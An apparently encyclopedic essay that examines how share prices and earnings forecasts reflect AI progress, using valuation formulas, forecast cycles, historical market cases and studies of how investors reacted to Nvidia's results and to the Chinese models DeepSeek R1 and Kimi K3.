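# Stock Prices and Earnings Forecasts as Evidence of AI Progress

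## How AI expectations enter share prices and earnings forecasts

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price moves with what investors expect those profits to be. Analysts at banks and research firms also forecast these profits, usually as earnings per share (EPS), which is a company's profit divided by its number of shares. Since artificial intelligence (AI) became a large business in the 2020s, investors, journalists and AI researchers have often used share prices and earnings forecasts to gauge the technology's progress. They interpret a rise in a chip maker's share price or profit forecasts as a sign that AI is advancing, and a fall as a sign that it is not. The reliability of these signs depends on how expectations about AI enter prices and forecasts.

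Good news about AI can lower the price of AI shares. In January 2025 the shares of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that seemed cheap to build. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. Three days later its shares fell 14% in one session, which left them more than 40% below their October peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The fall followed reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, was examining the company's accounting, but those reports cannot be the whole explanation, because the shares of three other chip makers fell by more than 10% the same day. Xinhua's account mentions no setback in what AI systems can do.

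### Three meanings of progress

Part of the confusion comes from the word "progress", which covers at least three things. Capability progress means AI systems can do things they could not do before. Deployment is the use of AI by people and firms, usually measured by number of users, volume of use and revenue. Economic effect is the change AI makes to output, productivity or living standards.

AI capability, deployment, productivity and profit do not always rise together. A laboratory may have a stronger model than any it has released. A firm may pay for AI tools and get little extra work done with them. A free model may raise output in thousands of offices without earning its maker any money.

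Shareholders own captured profit, which is different from all three: it is the part of a technology's benefit that its owners keep, rather than the part that goes to customers and rivals. A share price is therefore only indirect evidence about capability. Better systems have to lead to more use, the use has to be worth something, and this company, rather than another, has to keep some of that value. Any of these steps can fail. Even a figure that looks closely tied to deployment may be less direct than it seems. Of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in sales, $107.6 billion came from data centres, meaning chips and equipment for firms that intend to run AI on them. Those sales are good evidence that the buyers expect use to grow, but they don't measure use itself.

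### From expected profits to a price

The standard way to value a share is to add up the cash it should bring its owner in each future year, after scaling down each amount for the wait and the risk:

P = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here P is the price today, C₁, C₂ and so on are the expected amounts in year one, year two and each later year, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. The price can change because investors revise either the C's or r.

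The second route has nothing to do with AI, and its effect can be large. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10% cuts today's value of $100 due in ten years from about $46 to about $39, but takes less than $2 off the value of $100 due next year. The further off the profits are, the more a change in r affects the price, so a company whose shareholders expect AI profits in the 2030s is more exposed than a grocer.

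The discount rate is roughly the yield on safe government bonds plus a premium for bearing risk. News about inflation or central-bank policy moves the bond yield. *Stocks tumble as AI sell-off deepens, Fed's preferred inflation gauge rises* (Betz, 2026) describes a day when Nvidia, the AI developer Anthropic and large technology companies slid after new inflation data and alongside fresh tariff proposals. Higher inflation makes interest-rate rises more likely and so pushes up r, while tariffs can cut the C's. Analysts need to subtract both effects from that day's fall before using it as evidence about AI.

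Bond yields sometimes narrow the possible explanations for a fall in share prices. On November 20, when Nvidia fell 14%, the yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.05% to as low as 4.91%, Xinhua reported. A lower safe yield should by itself raise share prices. AI shares plunged anyway, so investors must have cut their profit expectations, demanded a bigger premium for risk, or both. We can't tell which from the price alone. Journalists offer explanations after the fact. *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, attributed the losses on November 19 to worries that the AI boom may be over. That may well be right, but it is an inference from the fall and adds little independent evidence.

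### One forecast, from guidance to price reaction

Earnings forecasts seem more concrete than share prices because each one predicts a specific figure that a company will later report. Nvidia's November 17 announcement ended one forecasting cycle and began the next, so it illustrates most of the steps in a cycle.

The cycle usually starts with guidance, a company's own public forecast. Nvidia said it expected revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027. Analysts had expected $125 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*), which is below the bottom of that range. Nvidia also raised its sales guidance for the following fiscal year.

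An analyst then enters the guidance into a model, usually a spreadsheet that calculates earnings per share from sales. Nvidia, for example, reported revenue of $115.8 billion at a gross margin of 74.8%, which left about $86.6 billion after the direct cost of the chips. Subtracting operating expenses of $9.2 billion left about $77.5 billion, and tax and other items reduced that to a net income of $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share. If the analyst adds $10 billion to sales and leaves the other assumptions unchanged, gross profit rises by about $7.5 billion, profit after tax by about $6.3 billion, and earnings per share by about 26 cents, or nearly a tenth. None of the inputs measures what AI can do, so any view the analyst has on that affects the forecast only through guesses about units, prices and margins.

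Data companies collect these forecasts and publish the consensus estimate, which is their average or median. The consensus for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was $427.70 a share for 2027 in early December 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026), though forecasts made a year ahead have on average been 5.9% too high. An earnings revision is a change analysts make to their forecast for a period before the company reports on it. If a company gives guidance of $130 billion when the consensus is $125 billion, analysts have an obvious reason to raise their forecasts. Such a revision mostly reflects what the company already knew about its orders, so twenty analysts raising their forecasts on the same afternoon should not be counted as twenty independent pieces of evidence about AI demand.

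When the company reports, the difference between its profit and the last consensus estimate is the earnings surprise. Analysts compare revenue with estimates in the same way. Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion beat the expected $109 billion by about 6%. The share price then reacts. Oreskovic reported that Nvidia's shares rose a little over 2% in after-hours trading, after falling more than 36% in a month. This price move is poor evidence because the company's co-founder and longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned. The company had further trouble in early December, when it delayed its formal quarterly filing and cited "material weaknesses", as MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reported.

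Across a whole index, revisions and surprises are easy to confuse. Butters (2026), in *Earnings Insight*, a weekly summary from the data company FactSet, tracked S&P 500 earnings growth for the last quarter of 2025. Analysts raised their forecast from 7.2% at the end of September to 8.3% at the end of December, which is a revision in the strict sense. By January 30, when a third of the companies had reported, the figure had reached 11.9%, and most of this second rise came from surprises. Two of the largest were at the aircraft maker Boeing, which booked a $9.6 billion gain linked to the sale of a business, and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova, which booked a $2.9 billion tax benefit. These two companies did the most to raise the industrial sector's expected growth from −0.3% to 25.6%. Someone who looked only at the index total might have credited AI with part of the increase.

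Beating the consensus is also routine. On average over ten years, 76% of S&P 500 companies have reported EPS above the estimate, according to Butters, and over five years total earnings have come in 7.7% above it. A company that beats by the usual margin therefore gives investors almost no news, and a small beat may even disappoint them. For the third quarter of 2026, most companies again beat their estimates, but by only 2.7% in aggregate, the narrowest margin in about four years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026).

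### How a forecast can rise while the price falls

Investors commonly relate a company's share price to its earnings forecast using the forward P/E, which is the share price divided by forecast earnings per share for the next twelve months. The price therefore equals forecast earnings per share times this multiple, so any change in price comes from a change in the forecast, the multiple, or both.

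A company's share price can fall while analysts raise their earnings forecasts, if its forward P/E falls enough. For example, a company with forecast earnings of $5 a share and a forward P/E of 20 has a share price of $100. If analysts raise the forecast by 10%, to $5.50, and the multiple falls to 17 over the same weeks, the price falls by 6.5%, to $93.50 ($5.50 × 17).

A small change in the discount rate or expected growth can move the forward P/E from 20 to 17. If a company pays out all its profit and the profit grows at a constant rate g forever, the present-value formula reduces to P = C₁/(r − g), so the forward P/E is 1/(r − g). A multiple of 20 fits a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, a gap of 5 percentage points. A multiple of 17 needs a gap of about 5.9 points. If investors raise their required return by 0.9 points, or lower their estimate of long-run growth by as much, the effect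 on the price will outweigh a 10% improvement in next year's profits. Real companies don't fit these assumptions exactly, but small changes in r or g can still outweigh a change in the twelve-month forecast, because the forecast covers one year and the multiple depends on all the years after it.

Butters calculated that the S&P 500 rose 38.3% between April and October 2025 while forward earnings rose only 7.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from a higher forward price-to-earnings multiple. In 2026 the pattern reversed, with earnings forecasts rising while the multiple fell. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported figures from the strategy firm Yardeni Research for the year to October 21, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026) reported later figures from the market commentator Charlie Bilello.

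| Case | Forecast earnings | Forward P/E | Price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | +10% | −15% | −6.5% | |
| S&P 500, April to October 2025 | +7.1% | about +29% | +38.3% | Butters |
| S&P 500, 2026 to October 21 | +31% | −13.5% | +13.3% | EconoTimes |
| S&P 500, 2026 to November 5 | +34% | about −20% | +7% | 24/7 Wall St. |

(The two figures marked "about" follow from the other columns.)

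Between the last two dates, earnings forecasts rose while the index lost nearly half its gain for the year. In *US MARKETS CALL*, Yardeni (2026) thought investors were pricing in a political backlash against data centres after the Democrats swept Congress in the midterm elections. Yardeni was recommending shares at the time, so had a reason to treat the fall as temporary. Still, a backlash would tend to lower price-earnings multiples without changing next year's earnings forecasts, however capable AI is.

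### What "priced in" means

The price could also fall to $93.50 without any change in how investors value a dollar of profit. The published consensus was $5, but suppose investors privately expected $5.88 and paid 17 times that, which also gives $100. If analysts then raise their forecast to $5.50 and investors come to accept it, the price falls to $93.50 at the same multiple, because the new forecast is still lower than investors had expected. Good news that investors already expect is "priced in", so the shares should move only to the extent that news differs from expectations.

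In *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much news is priced in by the time the public reads it, using 4.57 million articles about some 3,000 American stocks from 2023 to 2026. A language model sorted the articles by type of event and direction, and the researchers computed abnormal returns, meaning each share's return minus what the movement of the market would predict. From five days before publication to the close of publication day, shares moved 0.58% in the direction of the news. Twenty trading days later, the move had shrunk to 0.20%.

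Rumours show most clearly that share prices can react before ordinary news reports appear. Where an article reported a rumour and a later one carried ordinary news of the same type, the shares moved 0.36% on the day of the rumour and 0.01% on the day of the later report. Someone who looked only at the price reaction to the later report would have concluded that investors did not care about the news.

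The study has weaknesses, several of which Kargarzadeh and colleagues point out. Journalists write about price moves that have already happened, which makes investors look better at anticipating news than they are. Counting only first reports cuts the run-up around earnings news from 1.41% to 1.02%. Shares in the sample also drifted below the benchmark whether or not there was news, which exaggerates the later reversal. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the news data. Even in the study's own results, prices did not fully reflect earnings news right away, since shares kept drifting slightly in the direction of the news for weeks. These weaknesses do not justify treating the price move on announcement day as investors' full opinion of the announcement.

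### What would count as a reliable signal

A signal of progress is reliable if it is much more likely to appear when progress is real than when it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that upward earnings revisions occur in 80% of periods with real AI progress and in 60% of periods without it. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of progress and then sees an upward revision should raise that probability only to 80/(80 + 60), or 57%. For them to reach 90%, the signal would have to be nine times as likely with progress as without it.

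With these numbers, the absence of an upward revision is stronger evidence than its presence. No upward revision occurs in 20% of periods with progress and 40% of those without, so its absence lowers a 50% prior probability of progress to 33%. Four upward revisions in a row would raise the same prior to 76% if each were independent evidence. When analysts all work from the same guidance, the revisions are not independent and the increase is smaller.

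The strength of the evidence also depends on the kind of AI progress. An upward revision to Nvidia's sales forecast could be several times more likely when deployment is growing than when it is flat, but barely more likely when models are improving than when they are not.

In practice, a signal's usefulness also depends on its lead time and its share of false alarms. It must arrive before more direct evidence, such as test results or user numbers. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25 became public on November 17 and reflected purchases that customers had decided on even earlier. Share prices react much faster, but that helps little when they are reacting to an accounting inquiry. False alarms are signals that appear without real progress. In the invented example, 100 periods split evenly between progress and no progress would produce 70 upward revisions, 30 of them false.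 If only 20 of the 100 periods had real progress, 48 of the 64 revisions would be false, so the signal becomes less reliable as progress becomes rarer. Counting only large revisions would reduce false alarms but miss some real progress.

### Four views of what markets reveal

People who study or trade on these signals disagree about how well they would score as evidence of AI progress, and mostly hold one of four views. The first is that investors recognise real progress early, because they have money at stake and collect information that public measures miss or deliver late. The second is that share prices track the profit companies capture, so prices can fall while AI capability rises, or rise while capability stands still. The third is that the technology is real but enthusiasm pushes share prices and analysts' forecasts beyond what it will earn. The fourth is that markets underrate advanced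 AI, because investors give too little weight to a change much larger than any they have experienced.

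## The case that markets recognise real progress early

People who think markets recognise real progress early start from incentives. Traders who know that a company is worth more or less than its share price can profit by buying or selling, and their trades move the price towards what they know the company is worth. No trader needs to know everything for this to work. One investor may notice that customers keep renewing their AI subscriptions, and another that a chip factory has fallen behind schedule. Once both have traded, the price reflects both facts.

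Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in a 1945 essay that described prices as a way of pooling knowledge scattered among many people. In 1970 Eugene Fama gave the version that finance still uses, in which a market is efficient if its prices fully reflect all available information. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Ball, 2009) defended the theory after the crash of 2008, but conceded that it has "major limitations" and rejected the idea that an efficient market would have predicted the crash. Applied to AI, the theory likewise allows investors to be wrong about where the technology leads, because prices can reflect only the information available at the time.

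Investors expect much of the profit from AI to come years from now, so it matters whether share prices contain information about distant earnings. *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (Bai, Philippon and Savov, 2014) measures how well share prices have predicted later earnings since 1960. Over that period, prices became better predictors of earnings three to five years ahead, but not at shorter horizons. This gives some support to the view that markets recognise real progress early, although the study covers company profits in general, not new technologies in particular.

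### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded after launch at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Four listed companies had done most of the work on the shuttle. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) examines that day's trading in the four companies' shares minute by minute.

| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Return on the day |
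| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | −11.9% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −2.5% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −3.3% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −2.1% |

Within 13 minutes of the explosion there were so many orders to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three kept trading, fell 5% to 9%, and recovered most of the loss by the close. The next day's *New York Times* reported that nobody had any idea of the cause. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed in public that the seals in Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold, and in June the official commission blamed those seals.

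Thiokol's greater dependence on the shuttle may explain part of why it fell furthest, but probably not all of it. James Surowiecki, whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* retold the story, made this point in a discussion under Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005), noting that Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and car airbags. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that if investors had only been worried about shuttle delays, Thiokol's larger share of NASA business would have justified a fall of about 4.5%. The actual fall was more than seven percentage points larger. The calculation is rough, since a company can earn more of its profit than of its sales from one customer, but the gap is large.

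The size of the fall also looks reasonable in hindsight. Thiokol lost $200 million of market value that day. Maloney and Mulherin added up the company's later settlements and penalties and the profit it gave up by doing repair work at cost and by no longer bidding for a contract. The total was about the same, though most of it rests on an assumed profit margin of 10%. Meanwhile, analysts at several brokerages had told clients that investors were overreacting. In this case, the share price was a better guide than the published opinions of the people who forecast earnings.

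The Thiokol case is weaker evidence of early recognition than it first appears. Engineers at Thiokol and officials at NASA had known about the seals for at least a year. Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in Thiokol's shares around earlier launches and no unusual bets against them, so the share price did not reflect this inside knowledge until the shuttle exploded publicly. Investors identified Thiokol months before the commission did, but only after the explosion. Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also concluded that investors identified Thiokol, but made the more cautious claim that they did so within days rather than within the hour.

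It is also unclear who brought the information to the market. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported insider trades that day. They calculated that a trader who knew the other three companies were not at fault, bought their shares as they fell and sold at the close would have made $23,625. That is a return of 0.53%, less than half the Dow Jones index's 1.13% rise that day, which fits poorly with the theory that traders bring information into prices because they hope to profit from it. With four companies under suspicion, a random guess would also be right a quarter of the time.

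### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

The second case is closer to AI because it concerned a secret technology. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, and wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb. A colleague who knew refused to tell him. By his later account, he found the answer with a government yearbook and a call to a stockbroker, because only Lithium Corporation of America, among the companies that produced the candidate metals, had a soaring share price. Alchian circulated a memo, and the head of RAND suppressed it.

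No copy of Alchian's study survives, so Newhard (2014) rebuilt it in *The stock market speaks*. Newhard took one listed producer for each of the four metals Alchian had suspected (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and collected their daily share prices from the *Wall Street Journal*. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested its first bomb fuelled by a lithium compound, and the explosion was far larger than its designers expected. Lithium Corporation's shares had already risen 73% in the two months before the test, from $5.125 to $8.875, while the other three companies' shares had moved by between −12% and +10%. The price changed little for a few days after the test, but reached $13.125 by March 23. Over 1954 as a whole it rose 461%, compared with 61% to 64% for the others.

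Newhard interprets this as secret information reaching prices, but the secret was not well kept. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in 1952, and Newhard's timeline includes a *Wall Street Journal* article of January 28, 1954, which called the metal the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was cheaper and easier to transport. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 49% in January, but that monthly figure doesn't show how much of the rise came before the article. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing, and the company's profit for the first half of 1954 was nearly double that of a year earlier.

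Alchian's memory is weak evidence, because he recalled the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December of the year before the test, while in Newhard's data the shares began 1953 at $5.25 and ended it at $5.125. Newhard also left out two other listed lithium producers, one because it made too many other chemicals and one because it was still expanding its lithium plants, so the comparison does not show whether the whole industry rose or just one company.

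The share prices did point to the right metal, but it remains doubtful whether they contained any information that a careful newspaper reader lacked. The technology's success also did not bring quick profits. In 1955 Lithium Corporation's sales doubled, but its profit fell by 42%.

### What 1.8 million patents add

People retell the Challenger and lithium stories because investors turned out to be right, and nobody knows how often investors were wrong in similar cases. *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) gets around this problem by estimating a dollar value for each of 1.8 million patents that the US Patent Office granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010.

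The Patent Office announces grants on Tuesdays. Kogan and colleagues took the company's abnormal return from that Tuesday to the Thursday, R, and treated it as the sum of two parts:

R = v + ε

Here v is the value of the patent as a fraction of the company's market value, and ε is the effect of everything else that happened to the company in those three days. To separate them, Kogan and colleagues assumed that a patent's value is never negative and that ε follows a normal distribution around zero. They also needed δ, the fraction of the variance that comes from patents, which they estimated from how much more share prices vary in the days after a grant than at other times. Their estimate was 0.0145, meaning that patents account for roughly 1.5% of the variance in those three days.

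Given these assumptions, the best estimate of v for a company whose return was R is

E[v | R] = δR + √δ · σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = −√δ · R/σ

In this formula σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Kogan and colleagues multiplied the result by the company's market value on the day before and divided it by the number of patents the company received that day. About 56% of applications succeed, so investors should have priced in 56% of a patent's value beforehand, and the grant adds only the other 44%. To recover the full value, they multiplied by 2.27, which is 1/0.44. Their estimate for the median patent was $3.2 million in 1982 dollars.

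The formula is cautious, in that a patent's estimated value depends mostly on the size and volatility of the company that owns it and rather little on the price move. For example, if σ is 4%, close to the spread of three-day returns in the sample, the formula values a patent at 0.38% of the company when its shares match the market, 0.44% when they beat it by 10%, and 0.34% when they trail it by 10%.

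Kogan and colleagues checked the patent values they had estimated from stock price moves against the number of times later patents cited each one, a common measure of scientific importance. Each extra citation was associated with a value 0.1% to 3.2% higher, depending on the comparison. The lowest figure came from the strictest comparison, between patents that the same company received in the same year, where company size cannot explain the difference. They then gave every patent a random false grant date within its year and repeated the calculation 500 times. With false dates, the link to citations centred on zero, which is good evidence that the price moves on the true dates contain real information, even if not much.

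Kogan and colleagues also found that a company grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over the following five years when the estimated value of its patents, relative to its assets, was one standard deviation higher. The figure depended on whether they measured profits, output, equipment or staff. When its rivals' patents were worth one standard deviation more, the company grew 2.7% to 5.1% less. Citation counts did not show this damage from rivals, so share prices provided information that the scientific measure lacked. Part of the link could be circular, since fast-growing companies have high share prices anyway, but the results were similar when patent values were scaled by market value instead of assets.

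The market's reaction to a patent can also differ from its citation record. In 2001 IBM patented a system for reserving a place in an aeroplane's toilet queue. Later patents cited it 21 times, which put it in the top fifth for its year, but IBM's shares slipped slightly against the market, and the company later let the patent lapse. The share price correctly reflected the patent's low financial value. A patent can also make money mainly by keeping competitors out.

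### From these cases to AI

All three studies compare a company's returns with a similar baseline. Thiokol's shares fell further than those of other shuttle contractors, Lithium Corporation's shares rose further than those of companies producing other metals, and the patent study compares a company's returns after a grant with its returns at other times. A change in interest rates affects both sides of such a comparison, so its effect largely cancels out. A rise in AI shares as a group cannot be compared in this way, because the companies most suitable as controls are AI companies too.

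The questions were also narrow. Investors had to work out which contractor was at fault, or which metal was in the bomb, and an official inquiry or a declassified file later supplied the answer. AI progress consists of many improvements at many companies, most without a clear date. Event studies can test the price reaction to dated events such as model releases, but they need either large effects or many events. The average patent in the study by Kogan and colleagues was worth about 0.3% of its company's value. If a model release typically had a similar effect, and three-day returns varied by 4% for other reasons, it would take about 700 independent events for the average effect to be twice its standard error, and no AI developer has released that many important models.

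Secrecy can also keep progress out of share prices. Researchers at a privately owned laboratory may know for months that a new model is much better, but the laboratory has no share price to reflect this. The Challenger case suggests that even a listed company can keep inside knowledge from affecting its share price for a year or more.

Supporters of the first view can reply that the laboratory that designed the bomb had no share price either, and Alchian learned about its use of lithium from the shares of a supplier. Shares in a chip maker such as Nvidia could provide similar evidence about a private AI laboratory, which has to order equipment before it can train or sell anything. This reply has some force, but Alchian was comparing four metals with different producers, so a rise in one share pointed to one metal. AI companies use similar chips to train better models and to run existing ones,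 so a rise in chip orders can't by itself distinguish capability progress from deployment. A closer parallel to Alchian's method would be to compare how investors value the suppliers of competing technical approaches, such as two rival chip designs.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

Prices also cannot logically reflect everything that traders could find out. If they did, no trader would pay for research, because the price would reveal the results for free, and then nobody would collect the information that prices are supposed to reflect. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem.

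In their model a share will pay θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay try to infer θ from the price. They can't do it exactly, because the price also moves with random changes in the number of shares on offer, which they don't see. Traders go on buying information until those who pay are no better off than those who don't. At that point the squared correlation between the price and θ, which would be 1 if the price revealed θ completely, works out as

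ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. When n is large, the information traders can buy is a good guide to what the share will pay. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. If information costs four times as much, ρ² falls to 0.51.

The formula suggests that prices should reflect some kinds of AI progress much better than others. Anyone can test a released model for the price of a subscription, so c is low. For an unreleased model, c is very high, because outsiders can't test it and insider-trading law restricts trading by the employees who can. If a company's profit depends only weakly on the quality of its models, n is small and traders have little reason to study them.

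Defenders of market efficiency can accept all this, because their case requires only that prices be informative, not that they be perfect. One result of the model even supports them, since the amount of random trading does not appear in the formula. More noise makes informed trading more profitable, so more traders pay for information until the price is as informative as before. By this logic, a crowd of uninformed buyers chasing AI shares does not by itself make prices less informative. But the argument requires enough informed traders willing and able to bet against the crowd, and critics doubt that there are enough.

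### The moves nobody can explain

Researchers mostly can't match price moves to news, though they should be able to if new information is what moves prices. Roll (1988), in *R^2*, tried to explain the returns of large companies in hindsight, using general economic influences, the returns of other companies in the same industry and news about the company itself. These explained about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Leaving out every date near a news report hardly improved the fit, so the unexplained moves were not just reactions to company news. Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1989), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, could hardly attribute more than a third of the variance in the whole market's returns to economic news, and many of the largest moves came on days without any major news.

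Roll raised the possibility that the unexplained moves came from traders acting on private information. If so, prices reflected that knowledge before newspapers reported it, as the first view predicts. But private information could be used to explain any move, including one that happened for no good reason.

A better reply is that the early researchers measured news badly. Many stories in the business press have no bearing on a company's value, and NBER's *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (2013) uses text-analysis software to try to filter them out. Share prices were more than twice as volatile on days with relevant news as on other days. A later paper by Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, *Information, trading, and volatility*, attributed 49.6% of overnight company-specific volatility to such news, but only 12.4% during trading hours, so the reply is much weaker for price moves during the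 day.

Stock-price moves should be easiest to explain after earnings reports, since everyone knows when the information arrives. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports that the earnings surprise explains only about 5% of same-day moves. Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, tested whether AI models could do better. They gave the models the transcript of each company's earnings call as it came out and asked them to predict how the stock price would react. The test covered nearly 2,000 announcements in late 2025 and ran live, so the models could not have seen the answers in their training data.

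Standard methods explained up to 8% of the variation in returns. Adding a language model's analysis of the earnings call raised this to between 11% and 16%, and the best system, which kept a written rulebook and revised it after each mistake, explained nearly 20%. One rule a model derived from its errors was to treat record profits and 20% growth as neutral, because such news is usually priced in.

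That still leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. Defenders can point out that the explained share more than doubled when researchers had a better way to read the calls, so some of the apparent noise was information nobody had measured. The models also had little context. In slides from July 2026, Koijen and Levy proposed adding the company's own history and its competitors' calls, and they expect the share that can be explained to be well above what standard methods reach. They have opened the test to outside teams, which should show how much of the remainder is information. Until then, an investor who sees an AI company's shares jump after its results cannot assume that something in the results explains most of the jump.

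## The case that share prices track profits, not progress

Share prices might be a poor measure of AI progress even if they reflected everything investors could know about a company's future profits, because a share is a claim only on the company's own profits. People who make this argument say that most of the benefit of an innovation goes to customers and to rivals who copy it. They also say that the part a company keeps can grow or shrink as the technology improves, so progress can raise its share price, lower it or leave it unchanged.

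Some notation helps to show which premise does the work. Let B be the total benefit that AI is expected to bring, in today's money, k the fraction of B that a company keeps as profit, and O the value of the company's other business. The company is then worth

V = O + k × B

Suppose a company does nothing but AI, so that O is zero. If k stayed at 2%, a 30% rise in B would raise V by 30%, and the share price would be a good measure of progress, however small k was. But if a rival's advance raised B by 30% and cut the company's k from 10% to 7%, V would fall by 9%, because 1.3 × 0.7 is 0.91. So the argument holds only if k or O changes when AI improves, and a small k is not enough.

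### How little innovators keep

The best-known estimate of k comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he calculated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a company earns by innovating.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as a cut in the cost of making something. If a company learns to make a $100 product for $90, it can go on charging almost $100, or competition can force the price down towards $90. From the way profits moved with productivity in American business outside farming, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of such a saving, which would be 70 cents of the $10. He also judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up, while customers go on enjoying the lower cost.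 A simplified version of the calculation is

k = a × d/(d + λ)

where a is the fraction kept at first, λ is the yearly rate at which the extra profit erodes, and d is the discount rate minus the economy's growth rate. With a at 7%, λ at 20% and d at 9%, k comes to 2.2%. With d at 5%, which gives more weight to the distant future, it comes to only 1.4%.

A later version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a tiny fraction of the benefit. But we can't tell from an average over half a century and a whole economy how much of the benefit AI companies will keep. Nvidia, with a gross margin of about 75%, is clearly not an average innovator, although that margin compares its profit with what customers pay, not with what they gain. Nordhaus's figure is good evidence for the premise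 that most of the benefit goes to others, but it doesn't show that k changes. To show that, we need cases where progress and share prices moved in opposite directions.

### When the winners were not yet listed

Between 1968 and 1974 the value of the American stock market fell from 113% of GDP to 45%, and it stayed near that level for ten years. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, attribute the fall to the computer rather than to oil prices and inflation, the usual explanation. In their model, new capital destroys the value of old capital, but only after a delay. Investors who expect this mark down the old companies immediately, and the new companies add nothing to the market's value because they are still private or do not yet exist.

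The working-paper version, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2000), says this explanation requires that investors anticipated the information-technology revolution by early 1973, that established companies resisted the technology, and that the threat of takeover was too weak to make them adopt it. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that Microsoft went public only in 1986, and that by 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, with companies already trading on the major exchanges in 1968 accounting for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

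Jovanovic offers several pieces of evidence that computers were responsible. The shares that fell hardest in 1973 and 1974 belonged to the industries that used information technology most, while industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others. Households didn't cut their spending as people usually do when their shares lose value, which makes sense if they expected the economy to do well. And from 1974 to 1982 the shares of small companies beat the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four.

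This explanation is ingenious, but it requires investors in late 1972 to have worked out what computers would do to large companies in the 1980s. Intel had just developed its second computer chip, and the first affordable personal computers, which arrived within two years, had no screen or keyboard. A higher discount rate could also explain much of the fall. The price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 dropped from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years, as one would expect if investors required a much higher return in a decade of inflation. Jovanovic's replies mainly address the oil explanation and are weaker against this one, though a higher discount rate doesn't obviously explain why heavy users of information technology suffered most. It seems reasonable to think that computers caused part of the fall, but nobody has shown how much.

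If Hobijn and Jovanovic are even partly right, investors recognised real progress early, as defenders of market efficiency would expect. But someone using the index to gauge progress would have mistaken a fall that computers helped to cause for a sign that technology had stalled.

### Two Chinese models and the same fall in the index

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) has since compared two AI releases with known dates, those of R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on January 20, 2025. Moonshot AI, another private Chinese laboratory, released K3 on July 16, 2026. Both models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run them, and both came close to the best American systems of their day.

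| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (large, mostly technology companies) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI laboratory) | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI laboratory) | not listed | −35.1% |

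The S&P 500 moved in much the same way twice, but Taboga argues that investors were reacting to a different kind of news each time.

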